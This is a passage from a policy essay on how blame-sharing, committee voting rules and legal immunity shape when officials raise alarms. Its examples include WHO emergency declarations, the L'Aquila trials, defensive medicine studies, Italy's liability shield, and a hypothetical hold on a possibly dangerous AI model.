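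The evidence on the first supporter is also mixed. In Caputo and Duch's game, an unfair split won in twelve combinations of proposal and voting order. The first person to vote for it drew the most punishment in five of them, and the pivotal voter drew the most in only three. But in a version with five voters and no proposer, players punished the first supporter about as much as the second.

For an alarm committee, the blame that falls on the proposer may matter most. Somebody has to put the hold on the agenda, and that person could attract much of the blame for a needless hold even if all five members vote for it. A meeting trigger is useful here because no member has to call the meeting.

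In all these voting games, participants punish people for choosing to enrich themselves at others' expense. An official who votes for a needless hold has made an honest mistake about an uncertain danger, and critics may divide the blame for that quite differently. The games support the general idea that a group can shield its members from blame, but their figures cannot be applied to a real committee.

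### Why a smaller share of blame may not bring an earlier alarm

Suppose five officials take over the decision on the hold and split all blame equally. Each now faces blame of 1.2 instead of 6 for a false alarm, and 0.8 instead of 4 for a missed warning. If they cared only about blame, the threshold would stay at 60 percent, because dividing both numbers by five doesn't change their ratio. One official alone would have a threshold of 6/(6 + 4), and each of the five would have a threshold of 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8).

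Any improvement has to come from the officials' concern for the public, which in the example adds 0.02 to the weight of a false alarm and 1.98 to the weight of a miss. If joining a group leaves that concern intact, it counts for more relative to the blame. Each member then gives a false alarm a total weight of 1.22 and a miss a total weight of 2.78. Assuming that members vote as though their own vote will settle the matter, the threshold falls from about 50 percent to 1.22/4, or about 31 percent.

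Lowering the threshold for a hold from the single official's 50 percent to the committee's 31 percent is a small gain. If the probability of danger starts at 1 percent and doubles every week, it reaches 31 percent only about five days before it reaches 50. A committee that takes a week to convene would therefore order the hold later than the single official would have. Adding members lowers the threshold slowly. With twenty members it is still about 13 percent, compared with the public's 1 percent, and a committee that large is harder to convene.

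Committees may also make delay worse, because members who share the blame may also feel less duty to act. The finding that players felt less responsible for their gambles in a team is some evidence for this. If each of the five officials feels only a fifth as much concern for the public as before, every loss in the formula shrinks by the same factor and the threshold returns to about 50 percent.

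Critics may also divide blame unevenly. Suppose the minutes name the three members who voted for a needless hold, and critics divide the blame of 6 among them. All five members still share the blame for a miss. The threshold is then about 42 percent. If concern for the public is diluted as well, the threshold rises to about 63 percent, which is worse than with one official.

| Five-member panel | False alarm | Missed warning | Alarm threshold |
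|---|---|---|---|
| One official, for comparison | 6.02 | 5.98 | about 50% |
| All blame shared equally, concern for the public intact | 1.22 | 2.78 | about 31% |
| All blame shared equally, concern also divided by five | 1.204 | 1.196 | about 50% |
| Three supporters share blame for a false alarm, concern intact | 2.02 | 2.78 | about 42% |
| Three supporters share blame for a false alarm, concern divided by five | 2.004 | 1.196 | about 63% |

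Whether a committee does better than one official depends mainly on how much a real group dilutes its members' concern, which the experiments do not settle. A committee whose members take their public duty seriously and fear for their careers will do better than one official with the same fears. It will do no better, and may do worse, if its members mainly feel that somebody else is handling the matter.

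### How many votes should an alarm need?

The voting rule affects the result at least as much as the sharing of blame does. Suppose each of the five members examines the evidence independently, with a 60 percent chance of detecting a real danger and a 10 percent chance of seeing danger when there is none. Suppose, for now, that they all vote as they see it.

If each of the five members independently detects 60 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases, the panel's error rates depend on how many votes a hold requires. When one vote is enough, the panel misses a real danger only if all five members miss it, so it detects about 99 percent of real dangers (1 − 0.4⁵). But it also raises a false alarm whenever any member does, which happens in about 41 percent of harmless cases (1 − 0.9⁵). When the vote must be unanimous, false alarms almost disappear, but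 the panel detects only about 8 percent of real dangers (0.6⁵).

The table also gives the public's average loss, again counting a needless hold as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99. Before the members look at the evidence, the danger has a 1 percent chance of being real in one column and a 10 percent chance in the other.

| Votes needed for a hold | Real dangers detected | False alarms when there is no danger | Public's average loss, 1% chance | Public's average loss, 10% chance |
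|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.9% | 0.32 | 3.15 |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.05% | 0.66 | 6.56 |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 0.001% | 0.91 | 9.13 |

A simple majority, which many committees would choose by default, is never the best rule here. When the chance of danger is 1 percent, the public does best if two votes are enough for a hold. Above about 4 percent, it does best if one vote is enough, because a needless hold does little harm and a miss does a great deal. If holds did far more harm, requiring more votes would look better. Unanimity does badly in both columns, and a chain of five approvals also requires unanimity while adding waiting time. The American rule for critically weak banks works in the other direction, since two agencies must agree to keep such a bank open and either one can therefore prevent further waiting.

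Fear of blame causes a panel with a high voting threshold to miss even more real dangers. Suppose each member detects a real danger 60 percent of the time but, fearing blame, votes for a hold in only half of those cases, or 30 percent overall. The panel still catches 83 percent of real dangers under the one-vote rule, but its catch rate under the three-vote rule falls from 68 percent to 16 percent.

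The rule may also affect how blame divides. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* (Engl, 2022) proposes that people share responsibility when any one of them would have been enough to bring about the result, but that each bears it in full when the result needed all of them. Engl starts from an old puzzle of the first kind, in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties the bottle. The traveller dies of thirst, but he would also have died if only one enemy had acted. Engl tested the theory by asking people to rate responsibility in four invented scenarios, and their answers fitted it.

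For the five-member panel, this favours a low voting threshold. If one vote is enough for a hold, a missed warning requires all five members to stay silent, so each is fully responsible for it. Under unanimity, a needless hold requires all five to agree, so each bears full blame for it, but several members who block a justified hold can blame one another. A weakness of the one-vote rule is that a member who alone calls a needless hold has nobody to share the blame with.

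For company boards, Engl instead recommends a consensus rule, which does better than majority rule at getting directors to approve something that benefits shareholders. But the shareholders in that model can reward directors for approving it. As the relief donors knew, few people reward an official for preventing a disaster.

These calculations also assume that members judge independently. If four of them copy the first, every rule in the table detects 60 percent of dangers and raises false alarms 10 percent of the time. If they all copy one member in half of cases and judge independently in the rest, detection with one vote needed falls from 99 to about 79 percent. With three votes needed, detection falls only slightly, to 64 percent, but false alarms rise about sixfold, to 5 percent. A chair can reduce copying by collecting written judgments before anyone speaks. Public voting in sequence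 encourages copying and shows everyone whose vote completed the majority.

### The World Health Organization's Emergency Committee

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) consults an Emergency Committee of outside experts when deciding whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, the organization's most serious alert. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and be one that may need a coordinated international response. The committee advises on whether the event qualifies and what countries should do about it. The Director-General has to consider the advice but does not have to follow it.

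Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of overreacting to swine flu in 2009 and of waiting too long to respond to Ebola in West Africa in 2014.

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration, given that the regulations offered only a full emergency or none. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. WHO then knew of fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all of them in China. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and the virus had reached 18 other countries. The members agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) notes that this was the highest alarm available under international law at the time.

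The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events in 2021, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. If so, the committee's division delayed the declaration by about a week. It is less clear whether the delay mattered, because the panel also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration.

In June 2022 a committee advised Tedros against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. When it met again on 21 July, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75. Nine members still opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's agreement. If the committee had held the power itself, it would not have declared an emergency that week by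 majority vote, but it would have if a third of the votes had been enough.

By May 2023, when Tedros ended the mpox emergency, countries had reported more than 87,000 cases and about 140 deaths. The danger was real, but these totals don't measure how much the declaration did to contain it.

An advisory panel can sway an official's decision by changing the blame attached to each mistake. In the running example, suppose following the panel's advice halves the official's blame for a mistake, while going against it raises the blame by half. If the panel recommends a hold, blame for a needless hold drops to 3 and blame for a miss rises to 6, so the official orders a hold when the probability of danger is above about 27 percent. If the panel recommends waiting, blame for a needless hold rises to 9 and blame for a miss drops to 2, which puts the threshold at about 69 percent. When the official thinks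 the probability is between these thresholds, they do what the panel recommends. An advisory body therefore brings earlier alarms only if its members are more willing to act than the official they advise.

In July 2022, most members of WHO's Emergency Committee did not support declaring the mpox outbreak an international emergency. This does not show that they were protecting themselves from blame, because experts can honestly disagree about whether an outbreak is extraordinary. It is also unclear why the same Director-General waited when the committee was divided over COVID-19 in January 2020 but declared an emergency over mpox in 2022. He may have judged the evidence differently, or the criticism of WHO over COVID-19 may have made him more worried about failing to give a warning.

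### A higher alert level, and a declaration before the committee met

The January 2020 committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate alert level, below a full emergency. WHO's member states instead added a level above a full emergency. According to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, they adopted the change in June 2024, and it generally took effect on 19 September 2025.

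The new level, a pandemic emergency, applies only to a public health emergency of international concern caused by an infectious disease. The disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also be overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing both. The emergency must also require rapid and fair international action that involves whole governments and societies.

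For a hesitant Director-General, the added higher level could work much as an intermediate level would. An ordinary emergency is no longer the highest alert, so WHO makes a less dramatic claim by declaring one, and a false alarm should bring less blame. But if governments learn to wait for the higher level before acting, the ordinary declaration would become less effective at prompting action, even though it would be easier to make.

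An Ebola epidemic in 2026 was an early test of the amended regulations. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the disease on 15 May, according to WHO, and Uganda soon confirmed two imported cases. On 17 May Tedros declared an emergency covering the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that he found the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. He may have found it easier to declare the lower level of emergency because he could rule out the higher one, but one case is not enough to tell.

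In a briefing published by WHO (2026), Tedros said he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and cited the need for urgent action. The regulations allow this. If the Director-General and the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, the committee's task is to advise on what to recommend. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that the committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. In November, after the committee met again, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations.

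In this arrangement, one person raises the alarm, and a group then reviews it and decides what to do next. The public gets a fast decision, and the group shares responsibility within days, but the decider is still alone when most exposed to blame. Some workplaces similarly let one employee start a pause that colleagues then review, and a body that decides on AI emergencies could do the same. However, Ebola was a favourable case because doctors know the disease well, a laboratory test had confirmed it, and both governments agreed. In January 2020, by contrast, Tedros faced a new virus and had a divided committee.

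A quick declaration also could not make up for the time lost before anyone knew of the outbreak. PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency* reports that 50 people had already died by 5 May, when social media reports first alerted health authorities. The laboratory confirmed the disease ten days later, and the declaration followed only two days after that.

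## Legal immunity for officials who act in good faith

Legal immunity protects officials from lawsuits but not from other forms of blame. If WHO Director-General Tedros declares an emergency that proves needless, governments can criticize him, but almost nobody can sue him, because international organizations and their staff are largely immune from national courts. By contrast, a mayor who evacuates a town, or decides not to, may have to defend the decision in court.

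### Four kinds of legal protection

| Protection | What the official must show | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute immunity | The act was part of the job | Discipline, dismissal and public criticism |
| Immunity conditional on good faith | The official acted honestly and, under some laws, without gross negligence | A court may examine the official's motives before dismissing the case |
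| Payment of damages by the employer | The act was part of the job and usually not deliberate wrongdoing | The official may still be the defendant, lose the case or, if prosecuted, go to prison |
| Safe harbour | The official met conditions listed in the law | A dispute over those conditions, and no protection for sensible acts outside them |

American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their rulings, even rulings made out of spite. Few people would want to protect a mayor that much, so emergency laws usually make immunity conditional. Some require good faith, meaning an honest belief that the decision was right. Others withhold immunity for gross negligence, which is conduct that falls far below the expected standard of care but isn't intended to harm.

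In 1982 the US Supreme Court stopped using good faith as a test for officials sued over constitutional rights, because judges could rarely determine what an official had been thinking without hearing witnesses at trial. Courts now ask whether the official violated a right that was already clearly established.

When the employer pays, victims receive money and the official's savings are safe, but the official may still spend years as a defendant. A safe harbour is more predictable if its conditions are easy to check. For example, a law could protect anyone who orders the 72-hour hold after the monitor certifies more than three attempts in a week, but it would not protect an official who saw trouble and ordered the hold after two. Any of these protections can cover acting and waiting equally, although some Italian and South Korean rules favour action.

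### The American exception for discretionary decisions

In 1946 Congress let people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence but kept an exception for "discretionary functions". Under the statute, reproduced in Richards's *Federal Tort Claims Act Reader*, the government is not liable for an employee's use of discretion, or failure to use it, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". According to LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts*, Congress wanted to keep judges from using lawsuits to second-guess policy decisions. The exception covers both needless alarms and missed warnings. In 1953 the Supreme Court applied it to the Texas City disaster, in which fertilizer from a federal programme had exploded and killed more than 500 people.

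Courts now apply a two-part test, described in *Discretionary Function Exception*, a guide by the law firm Kreindler. The employee must have had a judgment or choice to make, and it must be of a kind that involves public policy. If a statute or regulation prescribes what the employee must do, there is no choice and the exception does not apply.

The test comes from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), brought by the family of a child who caught polio from an oral vaccine. The family argued that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the safety data that the law required from the manufacturer, and had released a batch that did not meet the safety rules. Advocate Magazine's *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception* explains that the exception did not bar these claims because the officials had no discretion to skip legally required steps.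 LSU Law Center's *Ministerial Tasks* contrasts the case with an earlier one, in which the government was not liable for failing to inspect an aircraft because the aviation agency could decide how to carry out inspections with the staff it had.

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to day-to-day supervision in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). A shareholder in an insolvent savings institution had sued over federal regulators' supervision of its managers and involvement in its operations. The appeals court had let part of the suit proceed, but the Supreme Court held that the exception also covers operational decisions. The test is whether policy considerations could inform that kind of decision, even if the official never thought about them, which helps officials who have to decide in a hurry.

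If the official in the running example worked for a federal agency, the exception would probably cover both ordering a hold and waiting, since each involves weighing public safety against the loss of the AI model. A binding trigger would change this. Once it fires, an official can still exercise judgment by overriding it in writing, but letting the two-hour limit pass without acting breaks a fixed duty, and the government could have to pay for the resulting harm. The same goes for a monitor who ignores the prescribed method of counting. Triggers therefore narrow immunity in a useful way, because the government loses its protection when its staff ignore a warning they had agreed to act on.

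Federal employees seldom pay in any of these cases. Since 1988, the government has replaced the employee as defendant when someone sues over the employee's negligence at work. The two-part test mainly decides whether victims can recover money from the Treasury, and it affects the official only through what the agency does afterwards.

States have their own emergency laws, and Virginia's covers warning services and evacuation from stricken areas, among other things. The state and its local governments are not liable for deaths, injuries or damage that result from such work if they were following the emergency law or trying to. Their employees have the same protection except for wilful misconduct. If a county official ordered an evacuation that proved needless, and somebody died in a crash on the way out, the official would have to show that the order was part of an attempt to carry out the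 law, but not that it was wise. On its face, the statute would protect even a grossly negligent order.

### The L'Aquila trials

In Italy, an official who gives no warning may face prison as well as a claim for damages. Under the Italian criminal code, failing to prevent an event that one has a legal duty to prevent counts as causing it. The constitution also obliges prosecutors to pursue crimes they learn of. Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011) argue in *The legal status of Uncertainty* that this combination puts civil protection officials on trial for forecasts that were always uncertain.

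The best-known case followed an earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a retired laboratory technician had been predicting a larger one. On 31 March 2009 Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, convened a group of experts in the city. Rosen (2014) reports that in a wiretapped call Bertolaso described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview recorded before the meeting that the tremors were a good sign because they discharged energy. The scientists correctly said that such tremors gave no basis for predicting a large earthquake.

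Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that official reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night when they would otherwise have gone outside, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. *Distributing epistemic and practical risks* makes clear that the scientists were accused of misleading the public with their advice. Many reports instead described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

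In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. The judge held that they had taken part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation" (Physics World). In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended, with no criminal record (Mackinnon, 2014). On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). The proceedings had lasted about five years, and an immunity that a court considers only at the end of a trial would not have spared the six scientists any of them.

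De Bernardinis was guilty of giving false reassurance, but Italian courts have also punished officials for doing nothing. In 2013 the former mayor of Sarno, a town near Naples, received a five-year sentence for not ordering an evacuation before landslides in 1998 that killed 159 people in Sarno and three neighbouring towns. *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015) describes the arguments at the trial over how much the mayor knew and whether he or the prefect, the central government's local representative, had the duty to warn. CIMA Research Foundation's *WikiProcessi report 2024* (2025) describes a ruling that a mayor becomes responsible on receiving news of a situation that could cause serious and widespread damage, which gives mayors who receive such news a strong legal reason not to wait for better evidence.

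Immunity would also remove a reason to order a hold early. Suppose the risk of prosecution in the running example raises the official's blame for a missed warning from 4 units to 40. The alarm threshold falls to 6.02/(6.02 + 41.98), or about 13 percent. A law that only abolished the risk of prosecution would return the threshold to about 50 percent. The official would feel much safer but would take longer to order a hold.

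### Whether Italian officials then warned more readily

At nine in the evening on 31 January 2013, three months after the convictions, the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana, in Tuscany, received a warning of possible strong tremors. At 22:19 he advised residents on Twitter to sleep away from home, then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Twenty minutes later the mayor of nearby Barga told residents of tall or unsafe buildings to leave, according to a timeline in Barganews (2013). Staff evacuated hospitals and care homes, and officials advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or schools. No earthquake came. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) quotes Franco Gabrielli, by then head of civil protection, calling the alarm the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence.

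Gabrielli had reason to be partial, since the court had just convicted his department's former deputy head and the department was keen to point out that the mayors had made the decision. The head of Italy's earthquake institute also blamed poor communication between the levels of government that night. The same valley had a similar alarm in 1985, long before L'Aquila. Blitz Quotidiano (2013) reports that people left their homes then too, after a warning on the television news, and that critics accused the civil protection service of causing needless alarm when no earthquake followed. Italian officials can therefore get into trouble for false alarms as well as inadequate warnings, but few false alarms are likely to lead to a six-year sentence.

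In 2006 forecasters missed a storm that killed people in the province of Vibo Valentia, in southern Italy, and the resulting trial lasted more than three years. Altamura and colleagues found that weather alerts rose from 54 in 2006 to 131 in 2009, before the L'Aquila verdict, while the share of false alerts rose from 37 to 65 percent. They attribute the rise to officials protecting themselves. Storms with very heavy rain also increased, but only from 34 to 46.

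The series is too short to be strong evidence, as Altamura and colleagues acknowledge. Regions began issuing these alerts only in September 2005, so some of the growth may reflect adjustment to a new system. The share of false alerts peaked at 82 percent in 2007 and then fell. The percentages also match the result of subtracting storms from alerts, a calculation that assumes an alert preceded every storm.

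Scolobig describes how fear of prosecution changed the way managers used rainfall thresholds. When rainfall crossed a threshold, managers were supposed to decide whether to issue an alert, but they began to issue one every time because nobody wanted to be the person who had decided against it. Residents who experience many false alerts tend to respond less to the next one. The problem apparently persists, since CIMA Research Foundation's *Natural disasters and criminal liability* (2026), which presents a new book on the subject, still warns that the threat of prosecution pushes civil protection staff toward extremely cautious scenarios.

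Fear of prosecution may distort the advice as well as the decision. Gabrielli's spokesperson told the BBC that scientists who put a risk somewhere between zero and 40 percent would now report 40, even if they thought it was closer to zero. A mayor with a sensible threshold for evacuation would then order needless evacuations because the reported probability was too high. This is one official's impression, but if it is accurate, there is a case for protecting advisers from prosecution even where the decision-maker can still be prosecuted.

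The Italian evidence suggests that punishing missed warnings makes officials warn more readily, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much more, or of how many of the extra warnings were worth having.

### What immunity changed in military hospitals

There is better data on doctors, because many more of them face lawsuits and hospitals record what they do. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses the US military health system to estimate how much care doctors provide mainly to avoid being sued. People on active duty could not sue over treatment in a military hospital. Their dependants could, and so could any patient treated in a civilian hospital, including those on active duty.

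Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides whether active-duty patients can sue. Frakes and Gruber measured the gap between the two kinds of hospital for active-duty patients, then subtracted the same gap for patients who could sue in both, such as dependants. The difference should be the effect of immunity.

Patients might still have chosen their hospital based on how ill they were. Base hospital closures helped address this problem because they forced many patients to use civilian hospitals. The online appendix by Frakes and Gruber lists 15 closures and shows that people living near a closed hospital became about 23 percent less likely to receive inpatient care in any military hospital. Active-duty patients who moved to a civilian hospital also gained the right to sue.

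Both methods gave about the same answer. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care and 22 percent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients fared worse, though they did not consider this conclusive. Fewer than one patient in a hundred died within a year, so deaths are an insensitive measure of harm in this group. LaPointe's *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* reports that the difference in care was larger in states that did not cap damages for pain and suffering, which fits the idea that fear of lawsuits causes it.

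Ordering a diagnostic test resembles a small escalation, because the doctor spends money now in case a danger is real. Immunity made doctors less willing to order tests, presumably because patients sue far more often over a missed cancer than over a needless scan. If officials faced the same pattern of lawsuits, immunity would make them slower to raise alarms.

Frakes and Gruber found a different result for childbirth in a companion study, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020). Using the same differences in the right to sue, they found suggestive evidence that immunity increased the use of caesarean sections, again with no measurable harm to patients. Lawsuits over operations that went wrong may have made doctors more reluctant to operate. Because immunity can reduce some interventions and increase others, a legislature would need to know which mistakes people sue over before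 granting immunity to anyone who raises alarms.

The size of these effects does not carry over to officials. Doctors treat hundreds of patients a year and can learn from colleagues' lawsuits, while an official may face one major alarm in a career. A doctor's mistake usually has one identifiable victim with a clear claim, but a late evacuation or a needless hold may affect thousands of people who cannot easily prove how it harmed them. Like officials, most military doctors receive a salary and earn nothing extra for doing more. This makes the comparison a little closer, although NBER gives it as a reason for caution in applying the results to other doctors.

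LaPointe reports that Frakes and Gruber prefer safe harbours to caps on damages but warn against basing the conditions for protection on what doctors already do. Current practice includes defensive tests, so a doctor who orders fewer than average might order more to gain protection. It would be a similar mistake to protect officials who wait as long as their colleagues usually do before raising an alarm.

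### Careers and reputation

Suppose immunity removes 90 percent of both kinds of blame in the running example, leaving 0.6 units for a false alarm and 0.4 for a missed warning. Adding the official's small share of the public's harm makes the threshold 0.62/3, or about 21 percent. If the probability of danger doubles weekly, the hold comes about nine days sooner than without immunity. Sharing blame equally among five people lowered the threshold only to 31 percent.

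It also assumes that 90 percent of the blame is legal, which is implausible for most officials. Nobody was going to sue donor officials in 2011 for making an unnecessary grant to Somalia. The exception is the aid workers who faced prison if supplies reached al Shabaab, and immunity would have addressed their fear directly.

| Share of both kinds of blame removed | False alarm | Missed warning | Alarm threshold |
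|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.02 | 5.98 | about 50% |
| 10 percent | 5.42 | 5.58 | about 49% |
| 50 percent | 3.02 | 3.98 | about 43% |
| 90 percent | 0.62 | 2.38 | about 21% |

Immunity has almost no effect if lawsuits account for only a tenth of the blame officials face. American bank supervision suggests this is usually the case. After *Gaubert*, federal supervisors had little to fear from lawsuits over how they used their discretion, yet GAO found that they acted late before the bank failures of 2008 and 2023.

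The evidence from doctors is similar. *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* surveyed 204 doctors. Of these, 90 percent had some form of indemnity cover, but 86 percent did not believe that they worked in a blame-free culture. In the American study, doctors in military hospitals seem to have practised defensively even though they would not have paid damages themselves, because since 1976 people who sue over negligent care in those hospitals have sued the government, not the doctor. The doctors may have disliked the investigation, or feared what a successful claim would do to their record.

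Legal protection may help officials least in the most political cases. In January 2025, President Biden pardoned Anthony Fauci, who had advised the US government on COVID-19, but Fauci still faced a hostile congressional hearing. *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition*, an opinion piece on that hearing, predicts that experts who expect such treatment years later will stop joining advisory committees, but it gives no count of experts who have declined. Even so, no immunity statute could prevent such a hearing, and most legislators would not want one to.

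Where an official faces personal ruin or prison for raising a needless alarm, immunity may still be the easiest improvement available. But someone should first check that the risk exists and that the law does not punish missed warnings more severely than needless alarms.

### What victims lose

Under absolute immunity, the victim usually bears the loss, whether a company loses three days of business to a needless hold or a family loses a relative because nobody ordered an evacuation. The first L'Aquila judgment ordered large payments to the injured and the bereaved as well as prison sentences. Under the American exception, people harmed by a federal policy decision may recover nothing from the official or the government, even if the official abused their discretion.

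Lawsuits also bring out facts. The wiretapped call about the "media move" became public during the 2012 trial, and the residents of L'Aquila might never have heard it otherwise. A legislature that grants immunity would need another way to find out what happened, such as the investigation an inspector general must carry out after a costly American bank failure.

Victims can be compensated without blaming an individual. The government can remain liable while the official is immune, or a fund can pay victims without a finding of fault. Congress moved in this direction in 2019, when it let active-duty service members, the patient group in Frakes and Gruber's study, claim compensation for malpractice from the Defense Department, though they still cannot take the claim to court.

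The source of compensation affects when officials raise alarms. If an agency has to pay companies for needless holds out of its own budget, its managers will press officials to order fewer holds, even if those officials are immune from lawsuits. Fear of overspending had much the same effect on aid agency staff in Somalia. A central fund would compensate victims without giving officials' superiors a reason to discourage future alarms.

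## Protection for acting but not for waiting

A legislature that wants officials to raise alarms earlier can use asymmetric protection, which shields them from liability for harm they cause by acting but not for harm they cause by delaying. Italy gave all its public employees this kind of protection from 2020 to 2025. South Korea exempts officials from discipline if they show initiative, which an official who simply waits would struggle to prove.

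Protecting officials from blame only for false alarms lowers the alarm threshold further than immunity for both mistakes does, because it reduces only their loss from a false alarm. If a law in the running example removes 90 percent of the blame for a false alarm, the official loses 0.62 units from a false alarm and still loses 5.98 from a missed warning. The threshold is then 0.62/6.6, or about 9 percent. If the probability of danger doubles weekly, the hold comes about 17 days sooner than with no protection.

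| Share of blame removed | Threshold if removed for both mistakes | Threshold if removed for false alarms only |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| 10 percent | about 49% | about 48% |
| 50 percent | about 43% | about 34% |
| 90 percent | about 21% | about 9% |
| All | 1% | about 0.3% |

Removing all blame for false alarms goes too far. The official would then order a hold whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.02/6, or about 0.3 percent, but the public wants a hold only above 1 percent. Suppose 1,000 AI models each have a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous. Waiting on all of them would miss about five dangerous models and cost the public 495 units. Holding all of them would cost 995 units, one for each needless hold. An official who faced no blame for false alarms would still hold them all.

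This overshoot does not depend on the invented figures. An official who faces no blame for a false alarm counts only a small share of the public's loss from it. For a missed warning, the official counts the same share of the public's loss plus whatever blame remains, so the official's threshold must be lower than the public's. To set it at exactly 1 percent, the law would have to remove slightly more than 99 percent of the blame for false alarms, and no legislature could be that precise.

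In practice, a law is more likely to do too little than too much, since it removes only the legal part of the blame. If that part is a tenth of the total, asymmetric protection lowers the threshold by two or three points. Overshoot is a serious risk mainly where officials fear little besides legal liability.

### How the Italian shield worked

Italian officials who cost the state money may have to repay it themselves. Prosecutors bring these cases before the Court of Auditors (Corte dei conti), which also audits public bodies. Since 1996 officials have had to repay losses they cause intentionally or through gross negligence, but not through ordinary carelessness. When a committee causes a loss, only the members who voted for the decision are liable, so a nervous member has a reason to vote against anything expensive. Italians call the resulting reluctance *paura della firma*, or fear of signing.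 imgpress' *Scudo erariale e riforma della Corte dei Conti* (2026) describes it as a fear of making decisions that could lead to damages or penalties.

In July 2020, after pandemic closures had damaged the economy, the government issued a decree that temporarily changed the rule. *Sentenza 132/2024* (2024), the Constitutional Court's judgment on whether the change was lawful, reproduces the wording. An official who caused a loss by acting was liable only if they had intended the loss itself, while one who caused a loss by failing to act was still liable for gross negligence. The government said it wanted officials to face a greater risk from doing nothing than from acting.

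Suppose a mayor had misread a flood forecast through gross negligence and spent 200,000 euros of town money on a needless evacuation. Under the shield, the mayor would not have had to repay it. If the mayor had instead ignored the forecast and the town had lost 200,000 euros of equipment that workers could have moved, the mayor could have been ordered to repay the loss. The shield covered only losses to public funds, so it would not have protected the mayor from prosecution for manslaughter, which the former mayor of Sarno faced after the landslides.

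The case that reached the Constitutional Court did not involve an emergency decision. Prosecutors accused a cashier in the Carabinieri, a police force that is part of the Italian military, of taking about 2.4 million euros with 78 unauthorized cheques between 2010 and January 2021. Other officers had countersigned the cheques without checking them. Nine of the cheques were countersigned after the shield took effect, and the shield covered those signatures because signing is an act. Officers who had only failed to check the accounts remained liable for gross negligence, although they had arguably contributed less to the loss.

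The Court of Auditors judges by the outward form of what an official did, so a signature counts as an act even when the fault lies in not having checked first. In the running example, letting the two-hour limit pass would be an omission, but signing a written override would probably be an act. The official who signed might therefore be able to claim protection even though the decision was to wait.

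A shield for action in general also protects approving a dangerous AI model, but not delaying its approval, so it can encourage hasty approvals as much as early alarms. Italy's shield was part of a decree meant to speed up public contracts and building work. A legislature that wanted earlier alarms would do better to name the protected decision, such as ordering a 72-hour hold.

### Why the Constitutional Court accepted it

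The Campania court hearing the Carabinieri case thought the shield was irrational because it covered all public work, including work unrelated to the economic recovery. The Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld the shield in 2024.

The Court began with changes in officials' work. Since the 1990s, Italian law has required them to achieve results as well as apply rules, which takes more judgment and leads to more mistakes. Meanwhile, European, national, regional and local rules had multiplied without much coordination, and public bodies had lost staff and money. Officials also had to choose between costly precautions and economic activity that might prove harmful, and they could not be sure what a judge would later call gross negligence. According to the Court, all this encouraged "defensive bureaucracy", in which officials avoid decisions to protect themselves from liability. The Court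 argued from these general trends and gave no figures for how often officials had held back.

The Court then weighed the danger that officials stop acting when liability is too strict against the danger that they become careless when it is too lenient. No rule avoids both, so a legislature has to decide which it would rather risk. But the Court said that parliament could not permanently limit liability to intentional harm for officials in general, because the public would then bear nearly all the losses and nothing in this branch of the law would discourage gross negligence.

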